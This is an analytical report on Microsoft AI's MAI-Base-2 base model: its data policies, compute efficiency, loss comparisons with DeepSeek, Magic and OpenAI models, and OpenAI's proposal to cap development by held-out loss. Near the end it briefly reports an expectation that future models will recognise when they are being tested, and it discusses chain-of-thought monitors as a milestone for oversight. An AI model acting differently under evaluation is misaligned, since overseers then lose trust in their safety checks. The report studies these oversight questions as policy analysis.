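MAI-Base-1's training mixture consisted of text. Microsoft AI used optical character recognition to extract text from PDFs, then deleted any text found inside figures. A geometry proof could therefore enter the training data without its diagram.

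To train a language model on images, developers usually cut each image into small squares. An encoder network turns each square into a list of numbers the same length as a text token's, and the model processes these lists in sequence with the surrounding words. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 4,096 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Merging each block of four neighbouring squares into one would leave 1,024 image tokens, about as many as in two pages of text.

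In the most common design, the model predicts only the text. It might predict the caption of a chart or the transcription of a photographed page. The image tokens affect the loss indirectly, because the model predicts the text better if it has extracted the right information from the image. Some designs also convert images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and train the model to predict those, which lets it produce images as well as interpret them.

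The older and cheaper approach is to finish training a text model and then attach an image encoder. A developer can reuse an existing model, and a failure with images doesn't endanger the main run. But the model then learns about images late, with a low learning rate and with experts that already specialise in text, and heavy training on images at that point can damage its ability with text. If images are present from the beginning, the router and the experts can adapt to them while the whole model is still changing, and a modest share of images in each batch is enough.

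Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested when to introduce images in training while developing Kimi K2.5. With the total numbers of image and text tokens fixed, it got better results from a small share of images throughout training than from a large share near the end. MAI-Base-2's image share of about a fifth fits that approach, though the result may not hold for another company's models and data.

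Images take a lot of compute, because the main network does about as much arithmetic for an image token as for a text token. The multimodal data took about a fifth of MAI-Base-2's compute (some 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs), which is three-quarters of what MAI-Base-1 used in its whole main phase. The better reason to add images is that people want a model that can read charts, screenshots and scanned documents. A shortage of text was a weaker reason, because Microsoft could have used this compute for a third pass over the text, which by the 2023 formula would still have been worth about 91% of a pass over new text.

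### No distillation, and no AI-written text in MAI-Base-1

A developer short of good text can also have a language model write more of it. Microsoft limited this for MAI-Base-1 with two rules. The first forbids distillation from other companies' models, and the second excludes text written by any language model, including Microsoft's own, from pre-training. Mid-training also excluded such text because it drew only on the pre-training collection. During reinforcement learning, Microsoft trained on outputs of its own models, which the first rule allows.

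Microsoft AI's technical reason for the first rule is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It says a model that imitates another is quicker to build but less robust and harder to steer through long reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since a model can pick up the form of an answer without the ability behind it. Testing the claim properly would require two large base models that differed only in whether they imitated another model.

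The commercial reason for excluding AI-written text is easier to assess. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in June that Microsoft was offering businesses lower risk through "clean and appropriately licenced data", and contrasted this with Anthropic's billion-dollar settlement. But excluding AI-written text doesn't resolve copyright questions about human writing. Licences cover only part of MAI-Base-1's data. Much of the rest is publicly available material, for which Microsoft relies on website owners' instructions to crawlers and on terms of use.

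Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had a limited influence on what MAI-Base-1 trained on. Microsoft AI used a small one to find documents with similar meanings and to represent pages for its quality classifiers. A larger one, with instructions tuned on about 2,000 human judgements, scored web pages about programming. Wherever a language model edited a document, it could only keep or remove existing text. Each such decision conveys at most one bit per section, far less than a written answer would, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense.

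The second rule is difficult to enforce. Microsoft AI runs a detector for AI-written text over web pages and excludes whole sites where its staff find a lot of it. The steps listed for GitHub remove files that conventional software generates, but they don't include a detector for code written by AI assistants. Code made up more than half of the training tokens and ran to June 2025, when many programmers already used such assistants, so MAI-Base-1 almost certainly trained on some AI-written code, even though Microsoft added none deliberately.

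For MAI-Base-2, the evidence supports only the first rule, against distillation, with any confidence. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), published in July just before the run began, describes training on traceable data without distillation as the company's general aim in building models. That doesn't exclude synthetic text from Microsoft's own models. The rule against AI-written text comes from the report on MAI-Base-1, and it isn't known whether it also applied to MAI-Base-2. Images would have made that rule harder to keep, because developers often use a model to write detailed captions for pictures that have poor ones or none. The later data cut-off would also have made it harder, since AI tools wrote a growing share of new web pages and code.

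The American start-up Arcee AI made the opposite choice with Trinity Large, an open-weight mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. More than 8 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens, nearly half, were synthetic. Much of the synthetic data came from rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites an existing document in another style or format. The facts come mostly from the original, so rephrasing can repeat a good document's content without its exact words, which should reduce memorisation. But the rewriting model can introduce errors, and its style spreads through the whole collection.

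Arcee's Trinity Large used about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, and MAI-Base-2 used about 625. Arcee therefore needed a lot of text for the size of its model, and it lacked the resources of a company that crawls 1.2 trillion pages itself. Microsoft could be stricter about its data. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell which policy produces the better base model.

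## Comparison with MAI-Base-1 and open-weight models

Held-out loss lets Microsoft compare its base models with models built on very different data and designs. In June 2026, MAI-Base-1 came second to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all four tests for which Microsoft published scores. In October, Microsoft reported that MAI-Base-2 had beaten every open-weight model it tried, including DeepSeek's, and that its recipe needed several times less compute to reach the same loss.

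### Where MAI-Base-1 stood in June

Microsoft AI scored six models on four of its nearly 40 held-out tests, using bits per byte, where lower is better. The code test was the source code of Microsoft's training software. Microsoft commissioned the other three tests from vendors.

| Model | Code | Questions and answers | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |
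| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Earlier Microsoft model, 23 billion active parameters | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

Microsoft excluded its tests drawn from public websites from the comparison. It had removed those pages from its own training data, but a rival might have trained on them, which would have inflated its scores. The June report may also have understated DeepSeek's lead. It links to the DeepSeek-V4-Pro repository, whereas the October comparison specifies DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. If Microsoft measured the post-trained model in June, the base model's lead was probably larger.

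Microsoft stressed that MAI-Base-1 clearly beat models with a similar number of active parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens, and Kimi K2 trained on only about half as many as MAI-Base-1. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the figures for three rival models, based on their published weights and their developers' reports. The last column assumes six FLOPs per active parameter per token.

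| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 489 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-1, main phase | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 364 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 675 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 50 trillion | 625 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

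In Magic's own runs, increasing compute about tenfold, from 1.6 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, lowered the loss by 4% on private code, 6% on research papers and 9% on mathematical reasoning. This suggests that doubling the compute at this scale lowers the loss by roughly 1% to 3%.

MAI-Base-1 used about twice as much compute as Kimi K2. Its loss was 1.5% lower on code and on science, 0.9% lower on questions and answers, and 0.2% lower on mathematics. These gains are no larger than the extra compute should have produced, and the gain on mathematics is well below that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about one and a half times as much compute as MAI-Base-1, and its loss was 1.0% to 1.7% lower, which is also roughly what one would expect. So MAI-Base-1 was a good model with an unremarkable recipe, which makes a large gain over it easier to believe than the same gain over a very efficient model.

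### What the October multiples measure

For October, Microsoft compared MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and with models from the Kimi, Qwen and MiMo families. Le Monde Informatique reports that MAI-Base-2 did better than all of them on Microsoft's held-out tests. The article gives two ranges of efficiency gains but no individual test scores. MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer FLOPs than DeepSeek's model for comparable results, and its compute efficiency was 6.3 to 12.7 times that of MAI-Base-1.

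The gain differs from test to test because loss falls at a different rate for code than for general knowledge, and because two developers rarely have equally good data on every subject. Microsoft's recipe can match DeepSeek's loss with a small run on subjects where DeepSeek's data was poor, but it takes a larger run where that data was good.

The twelvefold gain is therefore from the test most favourable to Microsoft, and the gain on the least favourable test was 4.2 times. Without separate scores, the geometric mean of the two, about 7, would be a fairer single figure. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman nevertheless told staff that the new model needed only a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, without saying which DeepSeek model he meant.

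By the figures above, MAI-Base-2 took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The multiple in his remark describes a smaller, hypothetical run that would only match DeepSeek's loss. Dividing DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by 12.3 and by 4.2 gives 7.9 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 3% to 10% of what Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. At 625 tokens per active parameter, that would be a model with roughly 14 to 25 billion active parameters, and Microsoft's 16,000 chips could train it in one to four days.

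Le Monde Informatique notes that Microsoft used part of its efficiency gains to train a larger model, not only to cut costs. Magic puts the cost of a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on GB200 chips at about $4 million. At the same price per FLOP, MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $60 million, excluding the ladder.

A small part of the gain over DeepSeek may come from the ratio of tokens to parameters. DeepSeek trained its model well past the ratio that gives the lowest loss for the compute, presumably to make it cheaper to run. If Microsoft took its curve from ladder runs at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, the comparison would count the extra compute against DeepSeek. The effect should be modest, though. If the loss above the floor falls with the 0.3 power of both parameters and tokens, and the best ratio is 150, training at DeepSeek's ratio of 675 takes about 18% more compute than necessary, which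 is small next to a factor of 4 or 12.

### How much more effective compute

MAI-Base-2 used about 3.8 times as much raw compute as MAI-Base-1, and its recipe was 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient. Together, these gains mean that the MAI-Base-1 recipe would have needed roughly 24 to 48 times its original compute to match MAI-Base-2.

Multiplying the gain by the raw compute assumes that the gain stays constant as runs grow. If Microsoft calculated the gain at MAI-Base-1's loss, which a fairly small run of the new recipe would reach, it would have to assume that the new recipe keeps its advantage in a run at least 24 times larger. If it calculated the gain at MAI-Base-2's loss, it would have to extrapolate the old recipe's curve 24 to 48 times beyond that recipe's largest run.

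The product also gives the 10 trillion multimodal tokens the same weight as text tokens. If those tokens contributed nothing to predicting text, and Microsoft calculated the gain from text-only runs, the raw factor would be about 3.1 and the range would be 19 to 39. The calculation also leaves out mid-training, which added about 12% to the number of tokens for MAI-Base-1.

Nobody could have done the equivalent run with the old recipe. Even the lower figure means 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At MAI-Base-1's ratio of tokens to parameters, that much compute would train a model with about 170 billion active parameters on almost 150 trillion tokens, more than seven times the unique text Microsoft had for MAI-Base-2. Effective compute should therefore be read here only as a way of expressing a lower loss.

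### Better data or a better method

Elie Bakouch, a researcher who works on pre-training, objected on X to the comparison with DeepSeek. If a developer tunes its data mixture on the same tests that it uses to measure its gain, the result will favour its own model over any outside one. This can happen without any test documents leaking into the training data, because choosing more text of the kinds that resemble the tests is enough.

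Microsoft AI chose MAI-Base-1's mixture by minimising the same weighted score that it uses to compare recipes on the ladder. Some of the tests in that score come from Microsoft's own data, such as its private code and people's conversations with its earlier models. DeepSeek had no reason to optimise for any of these tests.

When Microsoft trained small models on many different data mixtures, their losses on a test of graduate-level physics varied by up to about 6%. In Magic's smallest runs, lowering the loss on research papers by that much took about three times the compute. On a single test, a model trained on a good mixture could therefore need only about a third of the compute to match one trained on a poor mixture. Microsoft's advantage over a competent rival should be smaller, because its range includes mixtures that nobody would use in a final run.

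The June scores suggest that tuning can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft had already tuned MAI-Base-1's mixture on its own tests, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat MAI-Base-1 on all four published tests. The tuning may still have made up for a weaker method.

Bakouch's objection also applies less to the gain over MAI-Base-1, assuming Microsoft chose both mixtures in a similar way. That gain is at least as large as the one over DeepSeek. It could still be somewhat inflated, because Microsoft keeps revising the tests and the search, and the newer mixture may fit the current tests better.

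The known changes to the network and the optimiser probably account for only a minor part of the improvement. On the ladder for MAI-Base-1, going from 512 to 1,024 experts raised efficiency by about 14%, and putting experts in every layer, with a shared expert, raised it by 3%. For Muon, Qiu and colleagues found a factor of about 1.4, which is among the more favourable estimates. If MAI-Base-2 had all of these gains, including the one from doubling the experts, which Microsoft may not have done, the combined factor would be about 1.6. That leaves a factor of roughly 4 to 8 for better training settings, undisclosed changes and data. Data probably contributed a lot.

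Better data is a real improvement, and a company that wants a model to predict code well can be satisfied with choosing more and better code. Separating the effects of data and method matters for knowing whether Microsoft's methods would help with other data, or whether the lead would hold on other tests.

Microsoft could measure the separate and combined effects of the new method and the new data by training four ladders, one for each combination of old or new method with old or new data. If the new method gained a factor of 2 on the old data, and the new data gained a factor of 4 with the old method, then a combined gain of 8 would mean that their effects are independent. A higher combined gain would mean that each makes the other more useful. Microsoft already did half of this comparison when it trained otherwise identical models with 23 billion active parameters on two data mixtures,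 though at a far larger scale than necessary.

The equivalent experiment for the gain over DeepSeek is to train DeepSeek's published architecture on Microsoft's data. Any remaining advantage of Microsoft's own recipe would come from the method. Either experiment would be more convincing if it used new tests that people outside the company assembled after Microsoft fixed the data mixtures.

### Magic and the same yardstick

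Five weeks before Microsoft's post, Magic announced that its recipe matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with about 50 times less compute. Magic, which describes itself as probably the smallest team training models with a trillion parameters, published its multiples for each test and each rival:

| Test | Over DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Over Kimi K2 | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
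| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127 | 58 | 15 |

These figures don't depend on extending the curve beyond the largest run, because on every test DeepSeek's loss falls between the losses of two models Magic trained. On private code, Magic's run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs scored 0.202 bits per byte. DeepSeek's model used about 60 times as much compute to reach the same score.

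Magic also checked its measurements by running the open-weight models in two programs on two types of chip. It found faults in some of the software and asked the company Fireworks to check the results independently. Accuracy matters here because small errors in loss can greatly change the multiple. Judging by Magic's own runs, overstating DeepSeek's loss on code by just 1% would raise the multiple by roughly 30% to 80%. Magic extracted the text of its test documents with a different program from the one it used for its training data, because a model can learn the quirks of the program that prepared its text.

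Even so, the table supports Bakouch's concern. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and its advantage over DeepSeek is almost six times as large on computer science papers as on mathematics papers. A general improvement in method should help with both, so the data probably accounts for much of the difference. For the test of mathematical reasoning, Magic used Kimi K3 to write the worked solutions and kept those with correct answers, so a model scores well partly by predicting how Kimi K3 writes. Training on AI-written solutions would help with that, whether or not it made a model better at mathematics.

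The multiple also depends on the rival chosen, and one over DeepSeek will often look more impressive than one over a more efficient model. On mathematical reasoning, the same Magic recipe is 127 times as efficient as DeepSeek's and 15 times as efficient as Nvidia's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a natural reference because it had the lowest loss in Microsoft's June comparison, but it used a lot of compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra used about two-thirds as much. Magic writes in a footnote that Nemotron is ahead of DeepSeek "across the board", which doesn't quite match its own charts. Nemotron leads on only two of the seven tests in the table, though it is less than 2% behind on the others.

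If both companies' figures measured the same thing, Magic's recipe would be 4 to 12 times as efficient as Microsoft's. That is possible, but the companies used different tests, each on subjects it cared about, so comparing their multiples over DeepSeek doesn't show which recipe is more efficient. Both results do make it hard to believe that DeepSeek's recipe was close to the limit, since two unrelated teams each measured several times its efficiency on private text.

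Magic's claim also concerns a much smaller run. Its largest model used about a fifteenth of MAI-Base-2's compute. If the gain stayed constant at 50 times, that model would be equivalent to about 8 times DeepSeek's training run, compared with 10 to 30 times for MAI-Base-2 by Microsoft's figures. MAI-Base-2 would therefore still be the stronger base model by the companies' own numbers.

### From base models to finished ones

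Magic also compared post-trained models on 400 private competition math problems. DeepSeek's model solved 65% and Nvidia's Nemotron solved 27%, although Nemotron's base model had a 9% lower loss on mathematical reasoning. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker. Another possibility is that Nemotron had trained on more AI-written solutions, in which case its low loss would have overstated its ability even before post-training.

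Magic's models show that the base model still matters. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the model trained on 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs solved 31% of the problems, and the one with ten times as much pre-training compute solved 72%. The model with less pre-training compute had a lower loss on mathematical reasoning than DeepSeek's base model but solved fewer than half as many problems as DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had presumably put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

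Developers can also improve a finished model considerably without changing its basic design. In August, DeepSeek replaced its preview of V4-Pro with a production version that kept the same structure and added a module to speed up text generation. DeepSeek said the new version's agent abilities were "greatly enhanced", according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Microsoft's comparison covers the base model, so it doesn't reflect such improvements.

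Loss also doesn't measure how much compute and memory a model needs to run. MAI-Base-2 uses about 1.6 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek also designed for very long texts. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and a tenth of the memory for keys and values that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly higher loss in exchange for such reductions.

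Open-weight models have kept improving. In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 46, ahead of closed models such as xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44 (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). By early December, the Chinese company MiniMax had released M4, which it called the new state of the art among open-weight models in coding, long agent tasks and multimodal reasoning. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models with 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than MAI-Base-2 has, using clusters of 10,000 chips. These results are for finished models, so MAI-Base-2 will have no comparable results until Microsoft completes post-training.

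## Comparison with OpenAI's models and the proposal to publish loss

Microsoft's published comparison covered only open-weight models, because outsiders can't measure the base models of closed laboratories. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has rights to its models and research, so Suleyman could compare MAI-Base-2 with a model that nobody else could test.

### The claim to staff in October

At a staff meeting on 15 October, Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much compute to train, Business Insider reported. According to 凤凰网's account of the remarks, Microsoft had privately compared its model with OpenAI's, including the one behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud. Microsoft's model did better on measures of how well a model understands and predicts patterns in information. These measures sound like held-out loss. Suleyman said the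 comparisons drew on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models.

If he meant raw training compute, Spud took roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs, four times the 2.4 × 10²⁵ estimated for MAI-Base-2.

Nobody outside the two companies could check these claims. Microsoft had not released MAI-Base-2, OpenAI keeps its base models private, and Suleyman's reported remarks included no test texts, scores or compute figures. Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, noted that the comparison came only from those remarks and that Microsoft had given no public benchmarks.

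Suleyman had an obvious reason to encourage his staff, but Microsoft has little to gain from belittling OpenAI's models, since its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion. He also had better information than a rival would, because Microsoft has behind-the-scenes access to OpenAI's models, which Semafor describes as a shortcut for Microsoft's own researchers. This access makes the comparison more credible but the claimed saving less impressive, since some of the saving may have come from knowing what had already worked at OpenAI.

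Microsoft also had the advantage of going second. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*), so OpenAI had finished training Spud before Microsoft started on MAI-Base-2 in August.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He released alongside it the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. Pachocki wanted laboratories to use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

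The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

The decline was very uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

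Part of this pattern could come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has about twice the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But the tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

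Another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that loss has fallen faster on code, which OpenAI used for its test, than on other text, because developers now emphasize code more in training. Ivanov's results for open-weight models barely changed with the kind of text, which is some evidence that this isn't a serious problem. However, losses on individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's test uses code from a single company. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

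### MAI-Base-2 on the same test

Suleyman replied on X the same day. With OpenAI's permission, he reported losses on OpenAI's test set of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and 0.878 for MAI-Base-1. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as placing MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model".

The losses use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains. The table below converts them to perplexities. Its last column gives the geometric mean, over the test set, of the probability that a model assigned to the correct token.

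| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 2.41 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model with new results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

In October, Suleyman had said that Microsoft's model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. "In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim, and an executive whose model had clearly won would probably have said so. Both statements could be true, because the October comparison may have used different text. Microsoft's model could be ahead on a broad set of subjects and level or slightly behind on OpenAI's code, where OpenAI's models may benefit from training on similar code. But the public evidence supports only rough parity.

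The claim about compute is harder to assess, because a small difference in loss can represent a large difference in compute. In Magic's tests on private code, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 4%. At that rate, going from 0.819 to 0.80 would take almost four times as much compute. So a gap of 0.02 in OpenAI's favour would cancel a fourfold saving in compute by Microsoft, and people could reasonably describe models that far apart as in the same ballpark. OpenAI's chart doesn't settle this, because it gives dates but no training compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against FLOPs.

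The new figures are more informative about Microsoft's progress since its previous model. The loss fell by 6.7% from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. At Magic's rate, where ten times the compute lowers the loss by 4%, that drop would take about 50 times as much compute. If the rate were 5%, it would take about 23 times as much. Microsoft's efficiency figures imply 24 to 48 times as much effective compute, so the two estimates agree well, although Magic's rate comes from smaller runs and different code.

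This result also partly answers Elie Bakouch's objection that Microsoft had tuned its data on its own tests. OpenAI chose this text, and Microsoft would have had little reason to tune its mixture for it. But the test was not completely blind, because Suleyman replied within hours. Microsoft must have measured its models before the essay came out, and it may have had the test set for some time.

OpenAI has also made progress since GPT-5.6. The model at about 0.76 is 0.059 ahead of MAI-Base-2, which is in turn 0.059 ahead of MAI-Base-1. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, OpenAI improves by that much in about four and a half months.

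### Why the comparison is a special case

Suleyman could compare losses per token directly because Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models. Most other laboratories use their own tokenizers. Anthropic's, for example, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that a naive comparison of losses per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much more advanced than they are.

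If another company's model predicted OpenAI's code exactly as well as MAI-Base-2 does, but its tokenizer split the code into 25% more tokens, its loss per token would be 0.655 instead of 0.819. That is a bigger drop than OpenAI has achieved since GPT-4, but it comes entirely from dividing the same total loss by more tokens.

Both models would have the same score in bits per byte (0.295 if OpenAI's tokenizer averaged four bytes per token on this code). Suleyman said that future comparisons between laboratories might need this unit.

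They would also need different test sets. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case. OpenAI is unlikely to give its internal code to Google or Anthropic, and those companies are unlikely to give OpenAI their unreleased base models. If OpenAI published the code, other developers might train on it, deliberately or through their web crawlers, and it would no longer be a held-out set.

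One solution is to use newly written text, as Ivanov did. This works until the next generation of models has trained on it, so somebody has to keep collecting more. An independent organisation could instead keep a private test set and run it at each laboratory. Either way, the participants would have to agree on details such as how much text a model sees before it predicts a token, because more context usually lowers the loss.

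Laboratories can also publish useful losses before they solve all these problems. Don't Worry About the Vase recommends that they start by reporting their own models' losses on their own tests, since the most important information at first is how quickly each company's loss is falling. The figures for MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2 would show this for Microsoft AI even if OpenAI had published nothing.

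### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants to use loss to decide when development should stop and wait for safety research, because he thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, or equivalently better prediction. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises his evidence in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. At about GPT-4's level of loss, models began to benefit from writing out their reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

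He prefers loss to benchmarks of particular skills because those benchmarks soon become too easy for models, while loss has remained informative. Loss also measures the resulting model regardless of how much of the work AI did. This could soon matter much more, because Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

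In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be about a coin toss. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become better at recognising when they are being trained or tested.

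He therefore recommends that developers agree, by the time anyone first uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to challenge its safety case, meaning the argument that it is safe to use. They should also commit to limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. More limits would follow the first, each with its own condition.

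He leaves the hardest details open. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. He also hasn't said who would check that companies comply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, but Abu-Fadel points out that this doesn't make the proposal company policy.

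Suleyman's commitment was narrower. He fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and promised to share Microsoft's pre-training progress on a common held-out test, but he did not name a loss at which Microsoft would stop. 新浪网's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) adds that he committed Microsoft to promoting common evaluation standards and a way to coordinate the pace of AI development. So far Microsoft has volunteered only to publish results and help with coordination, although Faisal describes it as the first volunteer for shared limits.

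Microsoft also has less to lose than OpenAI by supporting the idea. MAI-Base-2 would need two more improvements as large as the last one to reach 0.70. A limit near that level would therefore stop OpenAI first and give Microsoft time to catch up.

### Objections to a limit on loss

The obvious problem with the proposal is that a base model's loss reflects only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce this loss, and OpenAI's models changed a lot between GPT-4 and its reasoning models while loss hardly moved. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI meant to leave all post-training unrestricted. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting only pre-training would be fundamentally insufficient.

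In Ivanov's study, benchmark scores at a fixed base-model loss still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. By this rough estimate, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov notes that this would still be better than no slowdown and might even be the right amount. But if companies could no longer improve their base models, they would presumably put more money and people into post-training, so the real slowdown could be smaller. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover gains from post-training, but he would have to say what they are.

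Companies could also cheat. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. For example, a developer could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and assign the remaining 10% to meaningless tokens. This would raise the loss from 0.70 to about 0.81, and the developer could quickly undo it. Davidmanheim accepts that such deliberate sabotage is trivial, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice such a crude trick, but training a model to be bad at one kind of text would be harder to detect.

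Microsoft published 0.819 to show how good its model is, so it had an incentive to make the number as low as possible. Under a limit, it would want a high number instead. Test procedures that people trust for comparing models may therefore not be good enough for restricting them.

Differences between tokenizers are easier to deal with. When people raised the problem, the OpenAI employees Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. They are right that the adjustment isn't hard, but Davidmanheim argued that if OpenAI wanted a common rule, it shouldn't have left its competitors to explain why the rule needed changing to be fair.

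Publishing loss is voluntary, and companies may be reluctant to reveal their progress to competitors. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and hoped others would follow. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase urges Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly, but the blog criticises it for not naming a specific measure instead.

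It is also unclear whether anyone could choose a sensible limit in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's uncertainty about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 supports this point. A limit could still be a useful precaution, but its exact position would be partly a guess. Stein-Perlman sees the same difficulty with lifting a limit, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe.

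Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute, and his second choice is to delay deployment. His main worry about restricting finished models is that research would continue and better methods would accumulate. If China stole those methods, the pause would probably end abruptly. A limit on compute could slow the experiments that produce them. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, argued that loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. By Microsoft's figures, efficiency contributed more than extra compute to the improvement from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2, and a limit based only on the compute in each training run would have missed the efficiency gains.

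## From base model to released models, and the safety work in between

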